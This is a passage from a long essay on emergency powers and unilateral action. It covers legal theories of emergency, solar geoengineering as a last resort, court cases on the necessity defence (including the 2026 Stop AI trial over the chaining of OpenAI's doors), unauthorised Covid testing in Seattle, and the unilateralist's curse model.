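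The legal scholar Paul Kahn replied to Scarry that Flight 93 offered little to generalise from, since nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or the anthrax mailings. Kahn also doubted that the public would restrain its leaders, because nationalism easily builds support for a war and people turn against it only when it fails. Charles Knight agreed with Scarry that speed was an excuse, but doubted that lack of time had much to do with the growth of presidential power. If Knight is right, proving that citizens can deliberate quickly will not return power to Congress.

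Scarry's 2011 book, *Thinking in an Emergency*, argues that people in a crisis fall back on habits, so it matters which habits they already have. Frykholm (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*, describes the book's four examples: resuscitation training, mutual aid agreements, Swiss fallout shelters and the constitutional rules for going to war. In an interview excerpted in The Fortnightly Review, Scarry said that "we build all the deliberation into the protocols". A bystander who has practised resuscitation, for example, can start at once because they did the thinking during training. Honig (2014), in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, explains that communities in Saskatchewan sign contracts specifying who will bring which tools to a flood or fire, so that not everyone brings a shovel.

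Even an emergency plan that leaves the public out may depend on the public's cooperation. The Swiss built shelters for all inhabitants, while the United States built them for its leaders. Scarry points out that a president fleeing Washington would still need ordinary drivers to pull over, and nobody has asked or trained them to.

Habits work best against dangers that people can foresee. Honig contrasts Scarry's examples with AIDS in the 1980s, an unprecedented disease that the US government neglected until activists forced it to respond. Prepared procedures can also be bad. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command as genuine. He judged it a malfunction and did not. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. The Soviet procedure left almost no room for deliberation,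 so the case supports Scarry's distrust of speed, but it also shows that someone may have to depart from a protocol.

### Acting fast and answering to law

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), rejected Schmitt's claim that law cannot govern a true emergency. He argued that a government has legal authority only if it can justify its acts under principles that protect people from arbitrary treatment, whether or not those principles are listed in a bill of rights. Judges, ministers and legislators all have a duty to uphold them. If ordinary courts lack the expertise to review a security decision, he argued, the state should create a body that can review it instead of exempting the decision from review.

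After September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without charge because it would not deport them to countries where they risked torture. The detainees could ask a special tribunal with expertise in law, immigration and security to review the finding that they were dangerous.

Dyzenhaus warns that legal oversight of emergency powers can fail in two ways. In a *legal black hole*, the government removes the law's protection altogether, as the United States tried to do when it claimed that its federal courts had no jurisdiction over prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In a *grey hole*, people get some kind of hearing, but it protects them so little that it mostly just approves what the government has decided. Dyzenhaus thinks judges should be especially careful not to help create grey holes, because a grey hole lets a government claim that it is obeying the law. A technology review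 board would be a grey hole if it saw only the evidence that the agency under review chose to show it.

In December 2004, Britain's highest court ruled by eight to one that the government's detention of foreign terrorism suspects violated human rights. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But the government had not locked up suspects who were British citizens, so the judges could not see why it needed to lock up the foreigners. Parliament replaced the law within months. Ministers had been able to act quickly and still had to answer to a court, though some of the men had spent three years in prison by the time it ruled.

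This kind of review after the event suits measures that a court can reverse, such as imprisonment. No court can recall a virus or an organism once someone has released it. Irreversible uses of technology therefore have to be reviewed beforehand, and that does delay them.

Other scholars doubt that law restrains governments the way Dyzenhaus hopes. The political scientists José María Maravall and Adam Przeworski argued that powerful people obey the law when it suits them. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule wrote in 2009 that black and grey holes were unavoidable, because legislators cannot foresee every crisis and judges defer to the executive during one. Evidence that officials ignore the law does not refute Dyzenhaus's argument, which is about what makes power lawful, but it does make the argument less useful as protection. Michael Ignatieff, in a lecture in the Gifford Archives,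 wanted governments to defend extraordinary measures before the legislature, the courts and a free press, and he acknowledged that this machinery "grinds slowly".

### How an issue leaves normal politics

A government can usually take exceptional measures only after persuading people that their survival is at stake. A group of researchers in Copenhagen that included Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this step *securitisation*, and the three studied it in *Security* (1998). Their theory treats declaring a threat as an action in itself, like saying "I do" at a wedding (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

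A *securitising move* is a declaration by a minister or other influential person that something with a claim to survival, such as a state, a nation or the climate, faces an existential threat. The move succeeds if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for emergency measures. The issue then moves "beyond the established rules of the game", and leaders can take actions that people would not normally tolerate. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, but only terrorism has gone through this process. The Copenhagen researchers generally wanted to return issues to normal politics and, according to E-International Relations, regarded security as a failure to deal with issues there.

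Securitisation theory suggests where citizens can resist, since a securitising move fails if its audience rejects it. But the audience may be as small as a president and a few advisers, as it was for the American atomic bomb, so its acceptance is not the same as public consent. The theory also explains how a claim succeeds, but not whether it is true. Some critics think climate change is so dangerous that governments should securitise it to mobilise enough resources.

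A legislature can declare an emergency without resorting to exceptional measures. In May 2019 the British House of Commons passed a motion declaring an environment and climate emergency. The following month, Parliament approved a target of net zero emissions by 2050, using a procedure already in the country's climate law.

### Solar geoengineering as a last resort

Solar geoengineering is a good test of this view because it acts fast. Cutting emissions to zero takes decades, whereas injecting sulphur into the stratosphere might lower temperatures within months. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, argued that governments were cutting emissions so slowly that they might have to consider such injections. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections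 beyond an environmental frame*, reports the advocates' main argument that cooling would allow time to phase out fossil fuels and remove carbon from the air. Reserving the technology for emergencies also has moral appeal, because nobody would have to bear its side effects unless the alternative was worse.

Horton tested this case against his three marks of an emergency: high risk, urgency and necessity. In 2015 scientists regarded about ten regional tipping points as plausible, including the collapse of ice sheets and the dieback of tropical forests. Using an assessment by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, Horton found none that was likely, highly damaging and abrupt. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice came closest, but experts considered the damage manageable. No known tipping point therefore passed both the risk and urgency tests, leaving aside whether geoengineering was necessary.

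That finding is weaker now. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that several tipping points become likely once warming passes 1.5°C, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in a 2025 paper on geoengineering that 2024 was the first year above that level. One of these tipping points, the death of tropical coral reefs, could take only about a decade, but two others, the melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, would take centuries or millennia.

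Even if a tipping point is real, geoengineering might not be able to stop it. *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, 2015) observes that slow systems such as ice sheets may give no reliable warning. Once anyone noticed the change, restoring the original state would probably require cooling the planet too much, and even that might fail. Fast changes, such as a sudden shift in a monsoon, are regional, but stratospheric particles act on a far larger scale and could disrupt rainfall elsewhere. To decide how much cooling to use, governments would also have to rely on the same climate models that had failed to predict the tipping point.

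Floods and heatwaves make poor triggers too. If a government began geoengineering and a disastrous drought followed, scientists would struggle to establish whether the intervention had caused the drought. They would find it equally hard to prove that geoengineering had prevented a disaster. Sillmann and colleagues concluded that an emergency can only be "declared", not "discovered", because declaring one involves values and interests as well as facts.

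Timothy Lenton and Horton both co-wrote that paper, and Lenton later helped devise the formula described above for the size of an emergency. One can believe that the climate is an emergency and still reject geoengineering as the response.

### Pleading necessity for the whole planet

A state that acted alone to cool the planet might breach its duty not to cause serious harm to other countries, and then plead necessity. Even if it met the conditions described earlier, such as facing a grave and imminent peril, the plea would fail under international law if the obligation the state breached excluded claims of necessity, or if the state had contributed to the danger.

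Predicting an emergency is difficult, and Markusson and colleagues pointed out that scientists also need time to agree on a warning and governments need time to accept it. These delays may use up most of the notice. Advocates are then tempted to justify pre-emptive action before they can specify the danger. Markusson and colleagues thought such arguments would persist and that ignoring them would be dangerous.

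The International Court of Justice interpreted these conditions in 1997, after Hungary abandoned a dam project it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary pleaded ecological necessity. The court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but found the dangers Hungary cited too uncertain. It added that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

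This reasoning would make the plea of necessity especially hard for large emitters to use, since they have contributed most to climate change. A small island state has contributed little, but it would still need to show that its cooling did not seriously damage another country's monsoon. The plea also applies only while the necessity lasts, and geoengineering may be hard to stop. If a state halted it suddenly while greenhouse gas concentrations remained high, temperatures would rise rapidly, an effect called *termination shock*.

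### What geoengineering's defenders reply

Many supporters of geoengineering research have given up the emergency argument. Horton himself prefers *peak shaving*, in which governments would gradually increase the cooling to a modest level while cutting emissions, then reduce it as emissions fell. In 2019, Peter Irvine and colleagues simulated a dimmer sun that halved the warming from extra carbon dioxide, and found that few places became worse off on the measures they checked. The result suggests that moderate use need not cause the damage critics fear from an emergency intervention, although dimming the sun in a model is simpler than spraying particles.

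Horton accepts that scientists may have missed a dangerous tipping point, so he does not rule out emergency use of geoengineering. But a gradual plan would give parliaments and treaty negotiators years to debate it. Geoengineering's more careful defenders and the defenders of ordinary institutions agree on this.

Scholars of international relations doubt that governments would use solar geoengineering patiently. Young argued that officials who think in terms of pre-emptive security might deploy it without any scientific threshold for an emergency, and that its existence alone could provide the justification. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, cite interviews by Olaf Corry and colleagues with national security professionals, who readily imagined it as a weapon. Climate scientists often reply that nobody could aim the cooling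 at one country. Möller and Young answer that a state could coerce others just by threatening to start or withhold it. They also mention a British think tank's suggestion that Russia might use it to cause disruption.

These interviews and scenarios are not evidence that any government has such plans, but they count against the emergency argument because a state with other motives could use a climate emergency as a pretext. They also point to the main weakness in the case for ordinary institutions, which is that there is no world legislature to keep in charge. A 1976 treaty bans hostile modification of the environment, but the United States insisted on weaker wording, and lawyers generally think the treaty does not prohibit solar geoengineering for non-hostile purposes. The treaty nevertheless coincided with a long taboo on such research.

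### When the remedy is the danger

Existential risk studies, which examines human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, faces a similar objection. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that this field, their own, has a high *response risk*, meaning that its proposed remedies could themselves do great harm. They blame its most influential approach, which measures a catastrophe by the enormous future value that humanity would lose and so can make almost any sacrifice seem worthwhile. They cite Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance in the vulnerable world hypothesis as an idea that an aspiring autocrat could use.

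Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is what governments have already done. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the power to launch its weapons and to build an unprecedented system of secrecy, without clearly making the country safer. Cremer and Kemp call the tendency of governments to reassert authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". They also cite a study of natural disasters that linked greater use of emergency provisions to more deaths, after accounting for severity. This correlation is suggestive, but badly prepared governments might both lose more lives and use more emergency powers.

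Cremer and Kemp want panels of ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposals for reducing existential risk before governments adopt them. They expect citizens to reject extreme sacrifices, and they cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the most able people. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem was trivial and did not support such claims. Citizens' panels can be justified without the theorem, since people who will bear a risk have a claim to be consulted even if they are no better at estimating it.

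Cremer and Kemp reject the possible defence that these scholars are only exploring ideas, saying the ideas have already reached a UN Secretary-General's report and the British government. A better defence is that the field contains its own warnings. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which Cremer and Kemp place within the approach they criticise, warns against fanaticism and irreversible unilateral action. Bostrom counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. The field's own principles therefore require it to count response risk, and Cremer and Kemp's complaint is strongest against proposals that leave this risk out.

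### If ordinary institutions cannot keep people safe

The political theorist Ross Mittiga made the most direct argument against always keeping ordinary institutions in charge in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021). He distinguished two levels of legitimacy. *Foundational legitimacy* requires a government to keep its citizens safe and remain able to do so. *Contingent legitimacy* requires it to use power in ways that the people it governs can accept, which today usually means democracy and individual rights.

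In normal times a government can both keep people safe and respect democratic procedures and rights. When the two conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because a government that cannot protect people is not legitimate at all. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people accepted severe limits on movement and assembly for this reason. Climate change is a graver threat, so Mittiga concludes that legitimacy may permit or even require authoritarian measures if democratic procedures block an adequate response. He offers this as a warning, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion should want governments to act before the crisis reaches that point.

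*‘Authoritarianism’ May Be Necessary to Fight Climate Change, Cambridge Study Argues* (2022), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, accepted that humanity faces genuine threats but denied that any of them require authoritarianism. Critics writing for ZNetwork reversed Mittiga's diagnosis, arguing that Western states have weak climate policies because they are not truly democratic.

Mittiga leaves aside whether authoritarian governments do better on climate, and cites some evidence that more deliberative democracies perform better. But his conclusion applies only if authoritarian measures would work where democratic ones had failed. He also criticises Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher most closely associated with putting safety first, for leaving unclear who decides whether a ruler is protecting the people. An authoritarian government facing a climate emergency would raise the same problem,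 since it could silence anyone who said it was failing.

Mittiga cites Washington State, where voters rejected a carbon tax in 2018, as an example of democracy blocking climate action. Three years later the state legislature passed a law that caps emissions and makes large polluters buy permits. Opponents forced a vote on repealing it in 2024, and about 62 per cent of voters chose to keep it.

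## The case for private people acting when governments fail

Mittiga feared that a democracy unable to deal with a grave danger might turn authoritarian. Some citizens, scientists and companies respond to the same failure by acting themselves. They rely mainly on the institutional failure claim. People leave their protection to the state because it can usually protect them better than they could protect themselves, and that reason weakens if officials know of a danger and do nothing. People who work with a new technology may also understand its dangers before any official does. Making them wait for permission from the institution that has failed seems perverse.

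Ordinary morality allows this on a small scale. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, and a passer-by may smash a car window to rescue a baby from the heat. In both cases, anyone on the spot could confirm the danger, the act obviously works, and the owner loses little. Disputes about risky technology seldom meet all these conditions.

### Persuading the public or acting in its place

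Some people break the law openly and accept the punishment, hoping to change minds. Others do what they think the government should have done, and their action takes effect whether or not they persuade anyone.

The standard account of civil disobedience comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who defined it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, non-violent breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. By accepting the penalty, protesters show that they still respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought people should reserve civil disobedience for clear and serious injustice, and should normally try lawful appeals first. His account often fits disputes about technology badly, because the two sides may agree about justice but disagree about how likely a disaster is.

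The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered that kind of dispute in the 1980s, when protesters were trying to keep American nuclear missiles out of Europe. Many of them thought the missiles dangerous rather than unjust. Dworkin accepted that such people might break the law to make the majority listen and think again. He found it much harder to justify making a policy so expensive or troublesome that the majority gave it up without changing its mind, because the protesters would be replacing the majority's judgment of the common interest with their own. This objection loses some force when the majority has never decided anything, as with superintelligent AI, which companies began trying to build without any legislature having voted to build it.

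Direct action of the second kind needs a stronger defence than protest does, because the public cannot ignore a changed ocean the way it can ignore a protester. It also becomes more dangerous as more people gain the ability to act alone.

### What a court requires

The *necessity defence* is the plea in a criminal trial that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The wording varies between countries, but a defendant usually has to show four things:

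1. The harm was imminent.
2. There was no adequate legal alternative.
3. The defendant reasonably believed that the act would help to prevent the harm.
4. The act did less harm than it was meant to avoid.

These conditions closely match the first five premises of the emergency argument. The sixth premise, that this actor is entitled to act, has no counterpart, because anyone who meets the conditions can use the defence.

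Campaigners against long-term risks can meet the fourth element most easily, since a chained door does far less harm than a ruined climate or human extinction. They usually fail on one of the other three. In Nanaimo, British Columbia, two climate activists called expert witnesses to support a necessity defence. According to The Daily Climate's *Climate activists convicted in court despite urgency of climate change*, Judge Ronald Lamperson had "no doubt" that climate change was an existential threat to life in Canada and everywhere else, but he convicted them because the peril was not imminent and unavoidable enough to excuse breaking the law.

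A California appeal court took a similar position in April 2026 in a farm animal case. Activists from Direct Action Everywhere had entered a chicken farm in 2018 and a duck farm in 2019 to film conditions and remove animals. At the 2023 trial, the judge refused to allow a necessity defence and, as The Daily Californian (2023) reported, asked what its limits would be if it covered nonhuman animals. The jury convicted the group's co-founder, Wayne Hsiung, of trespass and conspiracy.

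The appeal court agreed that the necessity defense was unavailable. As the lawyer John Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the judges relied heavily on the activists' careful preparation, which included consulting lawyers, hiring a veterinarian to assess earlier footage and training teams for different tasks. Both actions took place around the time of an annual activist conference. The judges thought this undermined any claim that Hsiung had no choice but to respond to an emergency. State law also lets private citizens complain to the authorities about animal cruelty, and there was no evidence that he had done so.

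The reasoning about preparation puts responsible activists in an awkward position, because planning makes an action safer but also counts as evidence against an emergency. This conflict is hardest on people who fear slow dangers. A distant asteroid can already be an emergency by Corbett's measure, but a court applying the California test would probably find that people still had years to write to Congress.

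Federal judges have said almost exactly that. In 1991 an appeal court considered protesters who had obstructed a tax office in Arizona to oppose American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest against something else, because Congress might always change its mind, so lawful politics is always an alternative. This seems too strong if the harm will arrive before Congress could act. But courts have a good reason to be strict. If a sincere forecast of disaster were enough, the defence would also cover someone who destroyed vaccines because they believed the vaccines would kill millions.

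Campaigners have occasionally succeeded with a necessity defense. In 2018 a Boston judge accepted it from 13 people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline, though prosecutors had by then reduced the charges to civil infractions.

### Juries that acquit anyway

English judges can withdraw a defence from the jury if they decide the evidence could not support it, but some juries have acquitted anyway. In April 2021 a London jury cleared six members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion of damaging Shell's headquarters, although the judge had told jurors that moral justification was not a lawful excuse.

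In July 2022, during a record heatwave, six doctors and nurses from an allied group cracked windows at JP Morgan's offices in London, because the bank finances fossil fuels. Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* (2026) reports that the first jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2024, even though the defendants had no legal defence left. At a retrial in February 2026 a second jury acquitted all six unanimously. (A barrister from the chambers represented two of them.)

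English courts have not been able to punish jurors for their verdicts since 1670, and a jury's acquittal sets no precedent. Juries also give no reasons, so a verdict like this doesn't show that the jurors believed in a climate emergency. They may have liked the defendants or thought the damage trivial.

These trials come close to the procedure Gross proposed for officials, in which someone acts outside the law, admits it and lets the public judge. They also show a weakness in using a jury to make that judgment. One jury could not reach a verdict on the cracked windows, and the next acquitted the defendants.

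### The Stop AI trial

Stop AI, a small group based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing artificial superintelligence. Its members began blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in October 2024. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed, they chained the company's front door shut and sat down. KQED, a public broadcaster with a reporter at the scene, reported that Guido Reichstadter, one of the organisers, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives.

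OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Reichstadter faced trial with two others, a co-founder of the group and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for four decades. They readily admitted blocking the business and went to court to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter wanted Altman to testify that he was knowingly endangering humanity. Altman's lawyers objected, and the court cancelled the subpoena in December.

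Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Kaufmyn thought the trial would take about ten days if the judge allowed that argument and less if he did not. She also hoped to summon Altman again. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, testified as an expert for the defence.

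The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the first of these because of free speech problems.

It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. In *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the Israeli news site ynet wrote that the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fears justified breaking the law. This implies that jurors weighed the defence, but a news summary is weak evidence of a judge's instructions. Russell's testimony doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge can allow expert testimony and still exclude the defence. The Stranger (2016) reported that in a 2016 trial of five people who had blocked an oil train in Washington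 State, jurors heard three days of testimony, including from a climate scientist, before the judge refused to let them consider necessity.

The appeal ruling on Hsiung suggests another reason why Begert might have admitted expert evidence. It came from the appellate district that includes San Francisco, less than six weeks before Kaufmyn's verdict. The judges rejected necessity but reversed two of Hsiung's convictions because the jury should have heard that he honestly believed necessity made his actions legal. Such a mistaken belief can defeat a charge that requires a particular intention, such as trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. Russell's evidence might have helped to show that Kaufmyn's belief was sincere, but the written jury instructions would be needed to confirm this possibility. Without them, nobody can safely treat the verdict as a jury's opinion on whether AI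 threatens humanity.

News reports also differ on the length of the sentence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported seven days, while Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reported two weeks. Begert imposed 14 days, but Mishaan explained in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* that Kaufmyn would serve only seven because each day in jail counts as two. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) attributed the shorter stay to time already served, but Mishaan's explanation is better, and ynet also cites California's rules for counting days. Kaufmyn entered jail on 14 August. She also had to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

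Even with a sympathetic instruction, Kaufmyn would have had a difficult case. She believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Although that is soon for a civilisation, a criminal court would not consider it imminent. The police had offered her a legal place to protest a few feet away, and chaining the doors of a closed office could hardly have delayed any research.

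After her conviction, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning to San Francisco's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". This is a sensible strategy, but by adopting it Stop AI concedes that a lawful route exists. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the dangers of superintelligence, told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress had not heard about these issues. If so, it is too early to say that Congress has considered the warning and refused to act on it, and Stop AI's claim that institutions have failed is weaker than the group supposes.

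The blockade makes more sense as persuasion. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend the group's press conference when the trial began. But Kaufmyn's imprisonment, believed to be the first for protesting against AI, brought coverage from several countries. She behaved well by Rawls's standards, since she acted in public, harmed nobody and said beforehand that she would accept the consequences.

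Most campaigners against AI reject violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities attributed to a co-founder of Stop AI who had recently left the group. Stop AI warned publicly that he might look for a weapon. When someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, Stop AI and the larger group Pause AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Fortune (2026).

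### Testing for Covid without clearance

The Seattle Flu Study, funded by Bill Gates's private office, had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms since before the pandemic. In early 2020 one of its leaders, the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu, realised that the swabs could show whether the new coronavirus was spreading locally. Her team had a working test, but its laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients, and the participants had agreed only to flu research.

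Chu and her colleagues asked for permission first. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention referred them to the Food and Drug Administration, which would not approve tests from an uncertified laboratory. On 25 February 2020 they started testing anyway. Within days they found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. They had no clearance to report the result, but they told public health officials, and the state laboratory confirmed it.

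Federal and state officials then told Chu to stop testing. A day later they allowed the team to test new samples from people who signed a revised consent form, but not the thousands of old ones. In early March state regulators stopped the work again until the laboratory could obtain clinical certification. A successor programme began on 23 March with the local health department as a partner, and let people swab their own noses at home. The FDA halted it in May because the programme lacked authorisation, and testing resumed in June.

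The teenager's infection was strong evidence that the virus was spreading in the community. The geneticist Trevor Bedford compared the virus's genome with that of the first known American case, from the same county in January, and inferred that it had been spreading unnoticed for about six weeks. Later work by Michael Worobey and colleagues suggested that the outbreak probably began with a separate arrival in February, so his estimate was probably wrong, but the unauthorised test was still right about local spread.

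Chu would have had a much better necessity defence than Kaufmyn, though nobody prosecuted her. The harm was days or weeks away, she had asked the responsible agencies, and testing the samples directly produced information that could save lives. The regulators had reasonable concerns that an uncertified laboratory might report false results, and that people who give a sample for one purpose have an interest in what else researchers do with it. Those concerns justified checking each positive result with the state laboratory, but they were a weaker reason for leaving thousands of samples untested while the virus spread.

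### Iron in the Pacific and sulphur in the sky

In July 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of an iron compound in the Pacific, west of Canada's Haida Gwaii islands, in a project led by the American entrepreneur Russ George. Plankton need iron, so adding it can produce a bloom that takes up carbon dioxide and may feed fish. The Haida village of Old Massett lent the company about C$2.5 million, hoping to restore its salmon and sell carbon credits.

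A large bloom followed, and fishers caught an unusually large number of pink salmon the next year. But salmon numbers vary greatly, and there was no comparable untreated stretch of ocean to use as a control. Nobody could establish whether the iron had helped, or how much carbon had sunk into the deep sea.

Most outsiders learned of the release only in October, from the *Guardian*. Canadian investigators searched the company's offices the following March. Countries in the London Convention and London Protocol, two treaties on dumping waste at sea, had agreed in a non-binding 2008 resolution that ocean fertilisation should go ahead only for legitimate scientific research. In October 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the restriction binding and let them add other kinds of marine geoengineering later. Two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before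 it takes effect, and by 2025 only a handful had.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, used far less material. In April 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman launched two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide meant for the stratosphere. He did not ask the Mexican government and had no instruments to check where the gas went. The company then sold "cooling credits", claiming that one gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

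By the company's own figure, offsetting the world's annual emissions of about 40 billion tonnes for one year would take 40,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. That is ten billion launches at four grams per balloon. The first flights therefore had no measurable effect on the climate. They were more like Stop AI's chain than Chu's tests, although the company was also selling a product.

In January 2023 Mexico responded to the precedent by announcing that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments on its territory, citing the lack of notice and consent. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know where the company was launching balloons, where it got its sulphur dioxide and which authorities it had contacted.

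### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Could anyone undo it? | How open was it? | Who bore the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI blockade | Police cut the chain the same day | Members announced it through a bullhorn | Mainly the protesters |
| Seattle tests | The team could stop testing, but not take back a result | The team asked regulators first and reported its finding | Participants, and anyone misled by a false result |
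| Pacific iron | Nobody could recover the iron | The village knew, but most outsiders found out three months later | The village's finances, other fishing communities and marine life |
| Make Sunsets | Nobody could recover the gas, but the amounts were tiny | Mexico had no notice, though the company later advertised | Almost nobody at first, but people in many countries if others copied it on a large scale |

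The Pacific project has the weakest justification. It was irreversible, it put other people's fisheries at risk, and it produced little reliable knowledge. The village's consent matters somewhat because local people had a stake in the salmon, but the village could not consent for everyone else who used the same ocean. The president of the Haida Nation's own council objected to the release.

Unlike Kaufmyn and Chu, the company and Make Sunsets also hoped to sell credits, which gave them a reason to overstate both the danger and how well their remedy would work. Financial motives do not make a claim false, but a private actor who judges the emergency, chooses the response and profits from it faces even fewer checks than the officials whose failure was supposed to justify the action.

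Chu's team gave the health authorities a finding they could confirm in their own laboratory, and left them to decide whether to close schools or warn the public.

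## Who can tell that there is an emergency

Another laboratory could check Helen Chu's finding within days because it concerned a virus already in a sample. Most claims of emergency are forecasts, so someone has to act on an estimate of a danger that may never arrive, and honest, competent people can disagree widely about such estimates. The chance of a mistake depends partly on how good the estimates are and partly on how many people are allowed to act on their own.

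### When any one of many can act

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 working paper; final version 2016) considers groups whose members all want what is best for everyone. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

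A simple model shows how often this will happen. Let V be the true value of an action, which nobody can observe. Each of N people estimates V with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. Each person acts if their own estimate is positive. One person then acts with probability p = Φ(V/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The action happens unless all N people hold back, so

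P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1 and σ = 1. One person wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent, and with ten it is about 82 per cent. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, in which a harmful action becomes more likely as the number of well-meaning people who can each act alone grows. Their estimates are right on average, but the person who acts is the one who has made the most optimistic error. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner has valued the item more highly than every other bidder and so may have paid too much.

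The curse matters most when the harm is about as large as the uncertainty. If V were −3, the chance that at least one of ten people would act would be only about 1 per cent, because hardly anyone would misjudge the harm so badly. The curse is a serious problem for new technologies because people have little experience with them, which makes σ large.

Real experts also share data, training and theories, so their errors are correlated. The table gives the chance that someone takes the harmful action when V = −1 and σ = 1.

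| Number of people | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when people's judgments are correlated, but their agreement is also less informative. If ten people all rely on the same mistaken theory, their agreement provides no more evidence than one person's opinion.

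### Sharing, voting and deferring

The obvious remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. If five people with independent errors act on the average of their estimates, they take the harmful action only about 1 per cent of the time. A majority vote does almost as well, at about 3 per cent. Both methods are much less effective when errors are correlated. Sharing may also be impossible when the evidence is dangerous, as it was for physicists who feared that discussing a bomb would help others build one.

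People who cannot talk to each other can still correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before acting. Each person's decision makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, which is a sign that this person may be too optimistic. In the example, if each of the ten people acted only on an estimate above about 1.1, instead of above zero, the risk would fall back to 16 per cent. Even with this higher threshold, at least one of the ten would act more than 99 per cent of the time if the action were in fact good, with V = 1.

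People can also defer to a law, a vote or an appointed decision-maker even when they privately disagree. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse.

The same arithmetic works against good actions when every member of a group holds a veto. If V = 1 and each of five people blocks the action when their estimate is negative, at least one of them will block it 58 per cent of the time. Chu's team faced something like this, since its tests needed approval from several bodies, each with a reasonable objection. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* complains that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history, because people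 acting alone began much of what is now regarded as progress.

That concession limits the principle but does not refute the model. Applying the principle requires knowing whether the action needs one willing person or everyone's consent. A laboratory can publish a dangerous genome on its own, but a researcher who needs five permits must get all five. People who make the institutional failure claim usually believe they are in the researcher's position. They may be right about the permits and still be wrong to act alone if many others could do the same thing.

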